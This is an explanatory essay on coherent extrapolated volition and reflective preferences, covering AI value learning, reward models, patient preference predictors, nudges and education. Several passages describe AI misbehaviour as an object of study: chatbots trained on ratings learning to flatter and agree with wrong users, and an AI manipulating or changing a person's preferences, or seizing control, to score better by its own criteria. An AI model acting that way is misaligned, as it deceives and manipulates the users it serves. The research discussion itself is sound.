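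Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think sensible accounts of people really are this long. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Their judgements vary between cultures, and sometimes a person changes their judgement after hearing an argument.

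Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three strange explanations are close to the simplest available, and that every explanation has an opposite of similar length. They didn't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, so this part of the case is a conjecture. If the sensible explanation turned out to be the shortest program for the child's behaviour, it would be shorter than its opposite by only the few bits needed to reverse everything. A margin that small could disappear in a different programming language, and the AI would be relying on it to decide whether the child loves or hates biscuits.

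### Assumptions that help

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants or whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as a roughly sensible choice. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an AI would need some too, because it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

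The strongest assumption is that the person is fully rational. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training AI on human feedback, cites a proof that under this assumption an AI can identify what someone values if it can also choose that person's tasks. For example, the AI could offer the child one apple instead of the biscuit, then two, and so on. Assuming full rationality rules out the perfectly bad chooser and the creature of habit, but it also rules out most of the mistakes that extrapolation is supposed to correct.

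A weaker assumption is that people make random errors, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a biscuit is worth 2 to a child and an apple is worth 1, the child takes the biscuit with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. An AI can work backwards from the 73% to infer that the child values the biscuit one point more than the apple.

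This goes wrong when the errors aren't random. Suppose the child takes the biscuit 95% of the time only because the biscuits are at eye level. The same formula gives a difference of about three points. The more reliably someone makes a mistake, the more strongly the AI concludes that they want the result. For example, it would infer that a smoker who gives in every evening has no wish to stop.

An AI can better infer what people want if it is told which particular errors they make. Researchers have built models of people who plan only a short way ahead or who give too much weight to the present. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulated people with known biases to study how much worse an AI's inferences become when its model of them is wrong. As the paper's full title puts it, irrationality can be both bad and good for this kind of inference. It can help, for example, by showing how strongly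 people prefer something. A perfect chooser takes the biscuit whether they slightly prefer it or adore it, but if someone errs more often when little is at stake, the frequency of their errors also shows how much they care.

Researchers have a list of the biases of simulated people but not of real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. It adds that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

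Another possibility is to examine how the person's brain reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice decides to call, so whoever has the better hand will win the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she'll probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented his manner, and that also requires assumptions.

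An AI that has learned some of a person's values can use them to infer others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of valuing a flu vaccination, which makes sense for someone who values staying healthy. The paper argues that an AI could work out people's attitude to a huge catastrophe in the same way, without ever seeing one. Extrapolation needs this kind of step from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. But the method needs a correct starting point, because an AI that began with the perfectly bad chooser's values would infer a whole system of reversed ones.

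Each of these methods supplies an assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, so none of them refutes their argument. The AI's conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Asking in plain language

Language models may have picked up many of these shared assumptions, because people often explain in writing what others wanted and where they went wrong. In a forum post called *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes telling a very capable language model to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". The instruction refers to the person as they were before the superintelligent AI existed, so the AI can't succeed by changing their mind.

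One commenter told Trott that he had reinvented CEV for a single person. Another objected that a model trained only to predict text would continue the instruction with whatever usually follows such words on the internet. If someone asked it for blueprints for a working fusion power plant, the best prediction would be fiction, since nobody has built one. A request for humankind's considered wishes might also produce fiction.

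This objection is weaker for chatbots, because developers train them further to follow instructions. But even if a model knows what a person would want, Trott's instruction alone doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

A third commenter suggests limiting how far the AI extrapolates. People who were twice as clever and had ten times as long to think might give fairly consistent answers, even if unlimited reflection led them to many different ones. That seems a sensible way to use a language model, since its training data contain many examples of people who thought about something for another week, but none of reflection lasting longer than a human lifetime.

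### What users' ratings measure

The further training often relies on ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which one people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reward models commonly use the formula from the biscuit example. If 73% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering answer scores one point higher. The ratings alone can't show whether people value flattery or merely fall for it, so the flattering answer gets the higher score either way.

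Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. They also argue that paying people to rate answers carefully doesn't solve the problem. A rater who can't check a legal argument has to go by how fluent, confident and long it is, so training rewards answers that sound right to non-lawyers.

What an AI can learn from people's ratings also depends on when they give them. The statistics student wants to pass but, on reflection, would want to understand the subject. At eleven at night, she may give top marks to a chatbot that does her homework. That rating doesn't reflect how she will feel in the exam, or whether she wants to be someone who needs the chatbot. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Positive Alignment* that users may prefer a quick answer to real understanding.

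*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists biases in human ratings that collecting more ratings wouldn't fix. The people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and raters may tend to agree with whatever they read or favour the option they see first. The paper also cites a finding that the preferences people show while talking to a chatbot differ from those they stated in a survey beforehand.

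A developer who noticed this difference would still have to decide which preferences to use. Rodemann and colleagues would rather give the AI explicit principles, because people are better at stating rational rules than at following them. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results where possible, for example by whether a business plan leads to a viable business. They acknowledge that someone must choose which results count, since advice about education could aim at higher earnings or at greater independence, and they say this choice should depend on the user's goal. For the statistics student, the original question remains whether her goal is to pass or to understand.

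### Asking for more than a first reaction

Developers can also ask people to think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* tested a way of doing this with 30 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada.

In the main study, 21 people watched a simulated farm where four agents each owned an orchard, and judged whether one agent was behaving respectfully. The system worked as follows:

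1. It sorted recordings of the agent into groups and showed each person a typical example from each group. The person said whether the behaviour was respectful and why.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using and suggested others they might consider. The person explained why each did or didn't matter, and could go back over the examples once if their idea of respect had changed.
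3. The system picked the recording it was least sure about and asked the person to judge it. For example, a recording that it rated 55% likely to be respectful would come before one that it rated 95% likely.
4. The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new recordings as that person would.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 recordings themselves so the researchers could check the system's predictions. A smaller study with nine people used the same method for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

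| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Similar system without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The respect scores average accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would give about 50%. Reflection improved the predictions by nine points in one study and 12 in the other, although the second study had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from four to 27 points. The conversation needed only four to six examples from each person. But in the driving study, where people agreed more, 30 plain labels worked better than reflection.

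Pooling everyone's labels failed completely for respect, because participants meant different things by it, and a single reward model trained on all the labels would not have matched anyone's definition. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven different features.

It isn't clear how much the system learned participants' existing views and how much it changed them. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading its suggestions. Participants labelled the test recordings straight after the conversation, so the system may have done well partly because it had just influenced the answers it was predicting. As with Ana and the zoos, different suggestions might have led the same person to a different view. A stronger test would be to give people different suggestions, wait a month, and check whether they still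 agreed with their labels.

### A person the AI has already changed

An AI that works with someone for years could instead go by what they think at the end. *Constructive Alignment* includes this idea as one of several limits on what an AI may do. The reflective-endorsement constraint is:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl

Here τ is everything that happens from the start to time T, including what the AI does, and θ_T is the person's preferences at time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person would be with τ, judging by θ_T, compared with readily available changes. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. The AI may therefore follow a course of action only if the person wouldn't seriously regret it, given the preferences they end up with.

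Suppose the statistics student uses a chatbot tutor for a year. At the end she wishes it had given her fewer answers and more hints, which it could easily have done. If her dissatisfaction is 3 and the limit is 2, the tutor has broken the constraint.

The tutor could have stayed within the limit either by teaching her better or by turning her into someone who didn't mind. In the paper's equations, a person's next preferences depend partly on the AI's actions and on how it presents information, so the AI helps shape the person who will judge it. The constraint alone therefore doesn't stop the AI from manipulating that person. This danger is plausible, given an experiment the paper cites in which altering the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people changed the emotions they expressed.

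Armstrong and Mindermann show why an AI might change what a person wants even if it thought the new wants probably didn't count. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 10 by their present wants. Giving them new wants that are very easy to satisfy would be worth 9 by their present wants and 200 by the new ones. If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the new wants are the right ones to use, changing the person is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the AI does it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an AI could also gain by taking control from an irrational person to serve that person's own preferences better.

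*Constructive Alignment* limits this with other constraints. One caps how far the person's preferences can differ, both at each moment and in total, from what they would probably have been under some baseline, such as a human tutor. Another requires that the AI not be expected to increase the person's factual errors.

These reduce the room for manipulation but don't eliminate it. A small permitted change may be enough to turn mild regret into mild approval, and a tutor could lower a student's standards without telling her anything false. The cap also compares average preferences, which might not change if a tutor was equally likely to make her obsessed with statistics or disgusted by it. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the AI would have to estimate them from behaviour, which raises all the problems of the biscuit example.

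A much stricter rule would let the AI act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. *Constructive Alignment* rejects this rule because doing nothing always passes, and often no other action would. Trott's solution is to consult the person as they were before the AI arrived. This removes the incentive to change them, but it also leaves out anything they learn afterwards, including from a good tutor.

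### Two proposals that differ from CEV

Two papers from 2026 discuss how their own proposals differ from CEV. They disagree about who should correct people's momentary preferences.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to set a minimum standard that no user or culture can change. The AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits it can adapt to different values. Kazeev and Phan agree with Yudkowsky that an AI shouldn't simply follow people's present preferences. But they object that under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), what is right still depends on what people would want. If idealised people approved of some lies told out of kindness, an AI following CEV would tell them.

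A doctor might get a patient to keep taking a treatment by exaggerating how well it works. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, but not exaggerate. This rule is more practical because people can already check whether a claim about a treatment is accurate, whereas nobody can check what humankind would want after a thousand years of thought.

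They still rely on some extrapolation. They recommend that AI learn what people would prefer if accurately informed about the consequences, which is the "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's proposal. Their minimum standard may also exclude less than they hope. They give the physical punishment of children as an example of a common practice that AI shouldn't endorse, but report that it is still legal at home in over 130 jurisdictions. An AI could accurately describe the harms of physical punishment and still need some further value to conclude that parents shouldn't use it.

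Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They describe CEV as a forerunner of their approach but don't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point. They have in mind many AI systems, working now for people and communities with different goals, rather than a single superintelligent AI.

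To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A user may authorise an AI to hold them to their longer-term goals, much as a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but keeps the final decision. Another user may prefer an AI that just follows instructions. The statistics student could ask her chatbot to refuse to do her homework, and if she asked it to do so the night before a deadline, it could remind her of her earlier request.

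This approach replaces much of CEV's extrapolation with a person's considered decision about what kind of help they want, which is easier to find out because the AI can ask. The approach helps less with people who never make such a decision. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot may have little reason to switch to a franker one, even if they would later be glad they had. Kazeev and Phan's standard would protect this person from false praise without waiting for consent, but developers would be deciding on their behalf.

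### What AI companies write down

Companies also give their models written principles. Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how the model behaves, but warns that the model might not always live up to it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, such a document is a way to give an AI normative assumptions that it couldn't get from watching people.

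The wording closest to extrapolated volition is the constitution's test of whether a person "would endorse on reflection" their reliance on the AI. Like Yudkowsky's definition, this test depends on what someone would think under better conditions. But it covers one person and one kind of decision, and doesn't require the model to combine everyone's wants or to imagine people far wiser than they are. The phrase also doesn't specify how long the person reflects or what they learn first. Those details hardly matter for someone who wants a piece of code and has no interest in programming, but they could determine whether a student who is supposed to be learning to program would endorse relying on the AI.

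Anthropic credits Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts of the document. He knows these difficulties well, having come up with the examples of the galaxy-sized brain and the novel that turns readers into egoists.

OpenAI's Model Spec stays closer to what people have told the model. In its example about job offers, the person can correct the model's assumption before it affects which job they take.

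## How is extrapolated volition used in human decisions?

Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers also gives people a chance to correct a guess about what they want. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, someone who wants to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree. A helper can tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, the helper should defer to him.

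Yudkowsky gave two reasons. People aren't reliable enough at predicting what someone else would want, and evolution has left them with a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". Better predictions would solve only the first problem, because someone who enjoys running a friend's life could use an accurate prediction as an excuse to run more of it. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

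Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to a very powerful AI. He imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing. He doesn't think giving Fred this genie would help him. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between the genie and a bullet.

He calls parents and children a dangerous exception to the limit. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate is enjoyable and a two-year-old can't understand the case for a balanced diet. So the parent has to go well beyond what the child would readily agree to. Yet parents are as prone to bad predictions and meddling as anyone else. Teachers have a more limited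 version of this authority.

With adults, people reason this way when they plan their own lives, make decisions for patients who can't speak, and design public policy.

### Deciding for oneself

Someone who asks what a better informed version of themselves would choose can predict badly, even though they aren't interfering in anyone else's life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 call one individual's extrapolated volition "personal CEV". They were writing about AI, and they think an AI might have to at least partly work out personal CEV before it could work out what humankind would want.

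Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how a parliament of their simulated selves had voted. Nobody can hold this vote today, but someone considering a job abroad can do a crude version by imagining how they would feel about it after the first winter and when their parents are old.

A commenter on the article asks why a vote should settle disagreements within one person when people don't accept voting as a complete solution to disagreements between people. One possible answer is that a person deciding for themselves can choose the voting rule and will live with the result.

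The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a similar idea for choices that will change what a person values. He spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and wrote a book about the problem. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he suggests thinking of yourself as a group of your past, present and future selves. Your present self makes decisions for the group until the next self takes over. Your future selves deserve some weight because your decision affects them, and your past selves may too if they made sacrifices for you.

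We can apply this to Paul's example of a child-free woman. She now rates her life at 80 and parenthood at 30, but as a parent she would rate parenthood at 95. Suppose that she would go on rating her child-free life at 80 if she kept it, and that we ignore her past selves. If her future self gets a share w of the weight, the two options are worth:

- Staying child-free: 80
- Having a child: 30 × (1 − w) + 95 × w = 30 + 65w

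Having a child is the better choice only if w is greater than 50/65, or about 77%. Pettigrew thinks she may give her present values a bit more weight than her future ones, in which case she should stay child-free. But she might think that forty years as a parent deserve far more weight than the few months she spends deciding. Pettigrew admits that his approach allows a wide range of weights.

Extrapolated volition also seems to need a rule about which future selves count. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a reply evidently written by Yudkowsky points out that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea. He doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge his possible futures by his present values, including how much he cares now about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. That rules out the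 heroin, but could also rule out parenthood for the woman in Paul's example.

People can also bind themselves in advance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes someone with a self-control problem as both a planner, who wants to quit smoking, and a doer, who lights the next cigarette. The planner might give a friend £200 to keep if he smokes before June. When he asks for the money back in April, he has heard the argument and still disagrees, but the arrangement only helps him if the friend refuses. Yudkowsky's rule therefore needs an addition for people who have asked others to ignore their later protests.

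Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee that the planner is the one choosing. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers picked free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than when choosing after lunch.

Another way to learn what you would want is to ask people who have already tried the option. In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom defend using other people's ratings, since hardly anyone has tastes so unusual that they would love a hotel everyone else hates. But ratings are less useful for choosing a career, which, like becoming a vampire, can change what a person values. The same person might end up glad to be either a dentist or a pianist.

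Bloom and Paul imagine an AI that finds people similar to you, checks which jobs made them happiest, and accepts an offer on your behalf. They agree that people want to make such decisions themselves. Bloom thinks most people would be comfortable using the AI's figures as long as they had the final say. Paul doubts this because she thinks people also want to imagine each life from the inside, which a happiness score doesn't let them do. Villiger (2026) similarly argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI can make ordinary choices faster and more accurate but can't supply the missing values in transformative ones.

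### Deciding for a patient who can't speak

An unconscious patient can't agree or protest, so a helper can't apply Yudkowsky's test. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, and ask them to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen if able, and a moral claim, that surrogates should make that choice. If nobody knows what the patient would have chosen, surrogates and doctors fall back on the patient's best interests.

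Substituted judgement extrapolates much less than CEV does. The surrogate imagines the patient able to decide, but no wiser. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion and has always refused them because she believes God forbids it. Her surrogate should refuse on her behalf. Working out what she would want if she knew more might first require determining whether God forbids transfusions, which few people would want a hospital to attempt.

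Ideally, the patient has left written instructions, called an advance directive. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) recalls that the Quinlan and Cruzan court cases helped Americans win the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. But *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write a directive, and that those who do often don't cover the situation they end up in.

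Surrogates are only moderately good at predicting what patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

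This result is discouraging and may be worse than it looks, because if 68% of patients wanted a particular treatment, a stranger who always answered "yes" would do just as well. However, the review recognises that making the decision may benefit families in ways unrelated to accuracy.

Yudkowsky's concern about meddling applies to surrogates too. In an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, the ethicist Walter Sinnott-Armstrong says that loving relatives may be unwilling to let a patient die even when they know the patient would want to. Others may be too willing, because of medical bills or an inheritance.

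### Predicting the patient's choice with AI

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would ask many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to the patient to estimate what the patient would choose.

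Critics objected that a prediction based on someone's age, religion or ethnicity doesn't respect them as an individual, even if it is accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) supports this objection by noting that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A predictor trained on records with this disparity might recommend resuscitating a Black patient who trusted her doctors and would have refused.

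In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose training a language model on data from or about the individual patient. They call this the "personalised patient preference predictor", or P4. They haven't finished testing a detailed prototype, but other researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea.

Two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It compared three models: one based on demographic data, one that used information likely to be in medical records, and one that used more personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

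In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 28 choices by each of 50 simulated cancer patients and asked it to predict 20 more. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented in May 2026, they tested it on 605 simulated patients choosing between donor kidneys.

| Who made the prediction | What they predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
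| Surrogates | Real patients' choices in hypothetical situations | 68% |
| Statistical models | Whether Swiss participants would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | Simulated patients' cancer treatments | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, shown one earlier choice | Simulated patients' kidney choices | 75.5% |
| GPT-4, shown five earlier choices | Simulated patients' kidney choices | 80.0% |

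The Swiss result is the best evidence that a computer can outperform relatives, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers. The 80% result is weaker evidence because the researchers generated the simulated patients from a statistical model of real patients' answers, and real people may be less regular. The type of choice also matters a great deal, since GPT-4 was right only 53% of the time when it had seen five of a cancer patient's choices. GPT-4 is old by now, though, and newer models might do better.

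None of these tests involved an actual patient who had lost the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues explain that such a test would be very difficult because patients who die can't say whether the prediction was right. The illness may also have changed those who recover, so they might answer differently than they would have before it.

Even a perfect record of a patient's past wishes might not show what they would want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. The paper recommends that a prediction be only one part of the decision.

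*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor of a patient's preferences adds nothing. If the patient left clear evidence of what they wanted, relatives and doctors can look at it directly and in context. If they left none, the prediction will merely sound plausible. This conclusion seems hasty when the evidence is scattered through twenty years of messages that nobody has time to read. An AI could still be useful then, especially if it showed the family the relevant messages as well as a prediction.

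Earp and colleagues report a better suggestion from the ethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style. People could use a P4 to draft an advance directive while they are still well. The AI would still be extrapolating, but the person could correct what it got wrong. This is more like telling Fred about box B than secretly moving the diamond.

### Nudges and the hidden chooser

A nudge influences people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, in which they say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets around to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically and lets them opt out, and Edna is glad to stay in.

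Sunstein willingly calls this paternalism, but only about the means to people's ends. He compares it to a GPS, which can find a better route than the driver could but lets the driver choose the destination. He uses the word "paternalism" more broadly here than people who reserve it for interference without consent.

People's own judgement is a less clear guide when they don't already have a goal. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no wish to switch. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, and she likes that one just as much. Mary judges herself better off either way, so her employer can't use her judgement to choose between the plans.

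*Nudge* also defines a bad choice as one that people would have made differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is very close to Yudkowsky's question of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Thaler and Sunstein published almost the same description in 2003, a year before Yudkowsky's essay.

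Infante and colleagues argue that this standard assumes there is a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, and that ordinary psychology distorts that chooser's decisions. They doubt that any such chooser exists. In one experiment they discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and asked for a selling price valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price was the mistake.

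Their main argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory for facts, and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, just as Joe does.

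If a truly rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to say that Joe had it all along.

This is a strong objection to claiming that a nudge reveals what Joe really wants, but it doesn't apply to every nudge. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are probably making a mistake. Edna had a clear goal before anyone nudged her. Joe may have a definite preference about a heart operation even if he has none about cake.

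Sunstein replies that asking people still rules out some nudges, such as a new display that leads customers to choose fruit they then dislike. But a nudge can also change what people like, and Sunstein himself recalls the end of *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. When people would be happy with any of several outcomes, Sunstein suggests investigating their welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. Sugden (2017) still maintains that *Nudge* switches between two meanings of "as judged by themselves" and would be less persuasive if it kept to one.

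Later writers have tried to avoid assuming that people have a perfect reasoning process inside them. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting people's preferences by appealing to whether their attitudes fit together. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up corrected preferences as the standard but argues that another standard can justify some nudges.

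SuperReasoner is in effect Joe's idealised self, so the objection also matters for CEV. Yudkowsky would say that Joe's volition about cake and fruit has a lot of spread, and that an AI should leave the choice open. A cafeteria manager can't do that, because something has to go at the front. She could still put the fruit there and say she did it for the customers' health, without claiming to know what they really want.

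### Who checks the answer, and who can refuse

| | What people consult | Who checks the answer | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding for oneself | Imagined selves and people who have lived the option | The same person, then and later | Yes, unless they have bound themselves |
| Deciding for a patient | Past wishes, relatives' guesses or an AI's prediction | Relatives and doctors | Usually only in advance |
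| Nudging the public | What people would choose with better information, thinking and self-control | Policymakers and researchers, partly by asking people | Yes, if they notice and make the effort |

The right to refuse a nudge can protect people less than it seems to. Automatic enrolment works on Edna because she puts off paperwork. A colleague who needs the money now may put off the paperwork too, and stay in a plan she doesn't want. Her failure to opt out is poor evidence that she agrees. The university could learn more by requiring everyone to tick "yes" or "no", but this would take away some of the help Edna was glad to have.

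Most of these ideas developed independently of CEV. Substituted judgement comes from medical ethics and law, and nudging comes from behavioural economics. Pettigrew names Buddhist ideas about the self, David Hume and twentieth-century feminist philosophers as his predecessors. Muehlhauser and crazy88, however, borrow explicitly from Yudkowsky, and the replies to their article continue that discussion.

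They also don't have CEV's requirement that many people's extrapolated wants agree. A surrogate has to consider only one patient, and Edna's university can enrol everyone in a pension that some would reject, because those people can leave it.

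## How can a teacher use a learner's reflective preferences?

Part of a teacher's job is to change what learners know, enjoy and care about, so a teacher can't simply choose as the learner would have chosen, which is what a surrogate tries to do for a patient. Someone who has never enjoyed a poem can't say much about what she wants from a poetry course, and by the end she may want things she couldn't have asked for at the start.

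Teachers could borrow a rule from Yudkowsky and teach towards what a learner would want from their education if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than relying only on the learner's present wishes or their own ideals. The statistics student who asks for help passing would want to understand the subject if she thought about it, so her tutor should teach for understanding. If another student would still prefer to spend the time on music after thinking it over, the tutor should help him pass efficiently, even if the tutor finds statistics beautiful.

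No published work seems to apply CEV to teaching by name. The rule adapts CEV by keeping the clauses about knowing more and thinking longer, but dropping the requirement that many people's wants agree, because the teacher is asking about one learner. Philosophers have reached similar rules by other routes, three of them decades before Yudkowsky's essay.

### A parent's wager

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin asks when anyone may restrict another person's freedom for that person's own good. He starts with parents, because nearly everyone agrees that they sometimes may. Children lack some of the abilities they need to make fully rational decisions, such as the ability to put off a pleasure for long. Dworkin thinks parents therefore have a duty to restrict them in various ways, but he sets a moral limit. The parent is wagering that the child will eventually see that the restriction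 was wise. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome.

A teacher who makes a nine-year-old learn her times tables is betting that the child will later approve, much like the parents Dworkin describes. But Eric Chwang points out that Dworkin's remarks were brief and covered only parents and their own children. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in detail in 1977. Extending it to teachers takes some care, since a teacher may know a child for only a year and will rarely find out whether the child came to approve. Whether that approval would prove the teacher right is a separate question.

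Dworkin quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation". Mill thought that the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least. This is a good reason not to rely only on a learner's present wishes. But a teacher can also use this argument to defend any lesson, by treating the learner's lack of interest as evidence that they need it.

Some philosophers have extended the parents' case to adults, arguing that making a man do what he would do if he were fully rational doesn't really oppose his will. Dworkin agrees with Isaiah Berlin that this argument is dangerous, and sees nothing to gain from disguising an interference. A teacher who keeps a boy in at lunchtime to finish an essay may be doing him a favour, but she shouldn't tell him he is there because he wants to be.

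For adults, Dworkin asks instead what protection fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own mistakes. They would probably accept some interference to secure goods that everyone needs, whatever their goals. He notes that people defend compulsory schooling this way. The argument is strong for compulsory reading lessons but much weaker for compulsory trigonometry.

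He also proposes two limits on paternalistic laws that make sense in a classroom too. Whoever wants to interfere bears the burden of proof, and they must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. A teacher considering compulsory revision sessions should therefore first find out whether good voluntary ones would work.

### Informed desires as the aim of a curriculum

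The British philosopher John White came closest to basing a whole curriculum on what learners would want. He describes how his view developed in an interview with Richard Marshall in *Curriculum and the Child Redux*. In *Towards a Compulsory Curriculum* (1973), he argued that well-being consists in satisfying the informed desires of a person who chooses for themselves. He defended the same view at length in a 1982 book on the aims of education. A Chinese-language study of that book, *J. White對R. S. Peters內在教育目的之修正及其重述*, uses the phrase "post-reflective desire-satisfaction", which is very close to satisfying a reflective preference.

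An appeal to what pupils want can support compulsion, because pupils can't have an informed desire for something they have never come across. White's school, for example, steered him towards medieval history, and he took it as beyond dispute that the good life for him meant studying it for ever. He didn't know that he could study philosophy at university. He discovered the subject only when a professor on his teacher-training course suggested an evening class, and then he was hooked. Making him try some philosophy at sixteen would have overridden his wishes at the time, but it would have helped him find out what he wanted.

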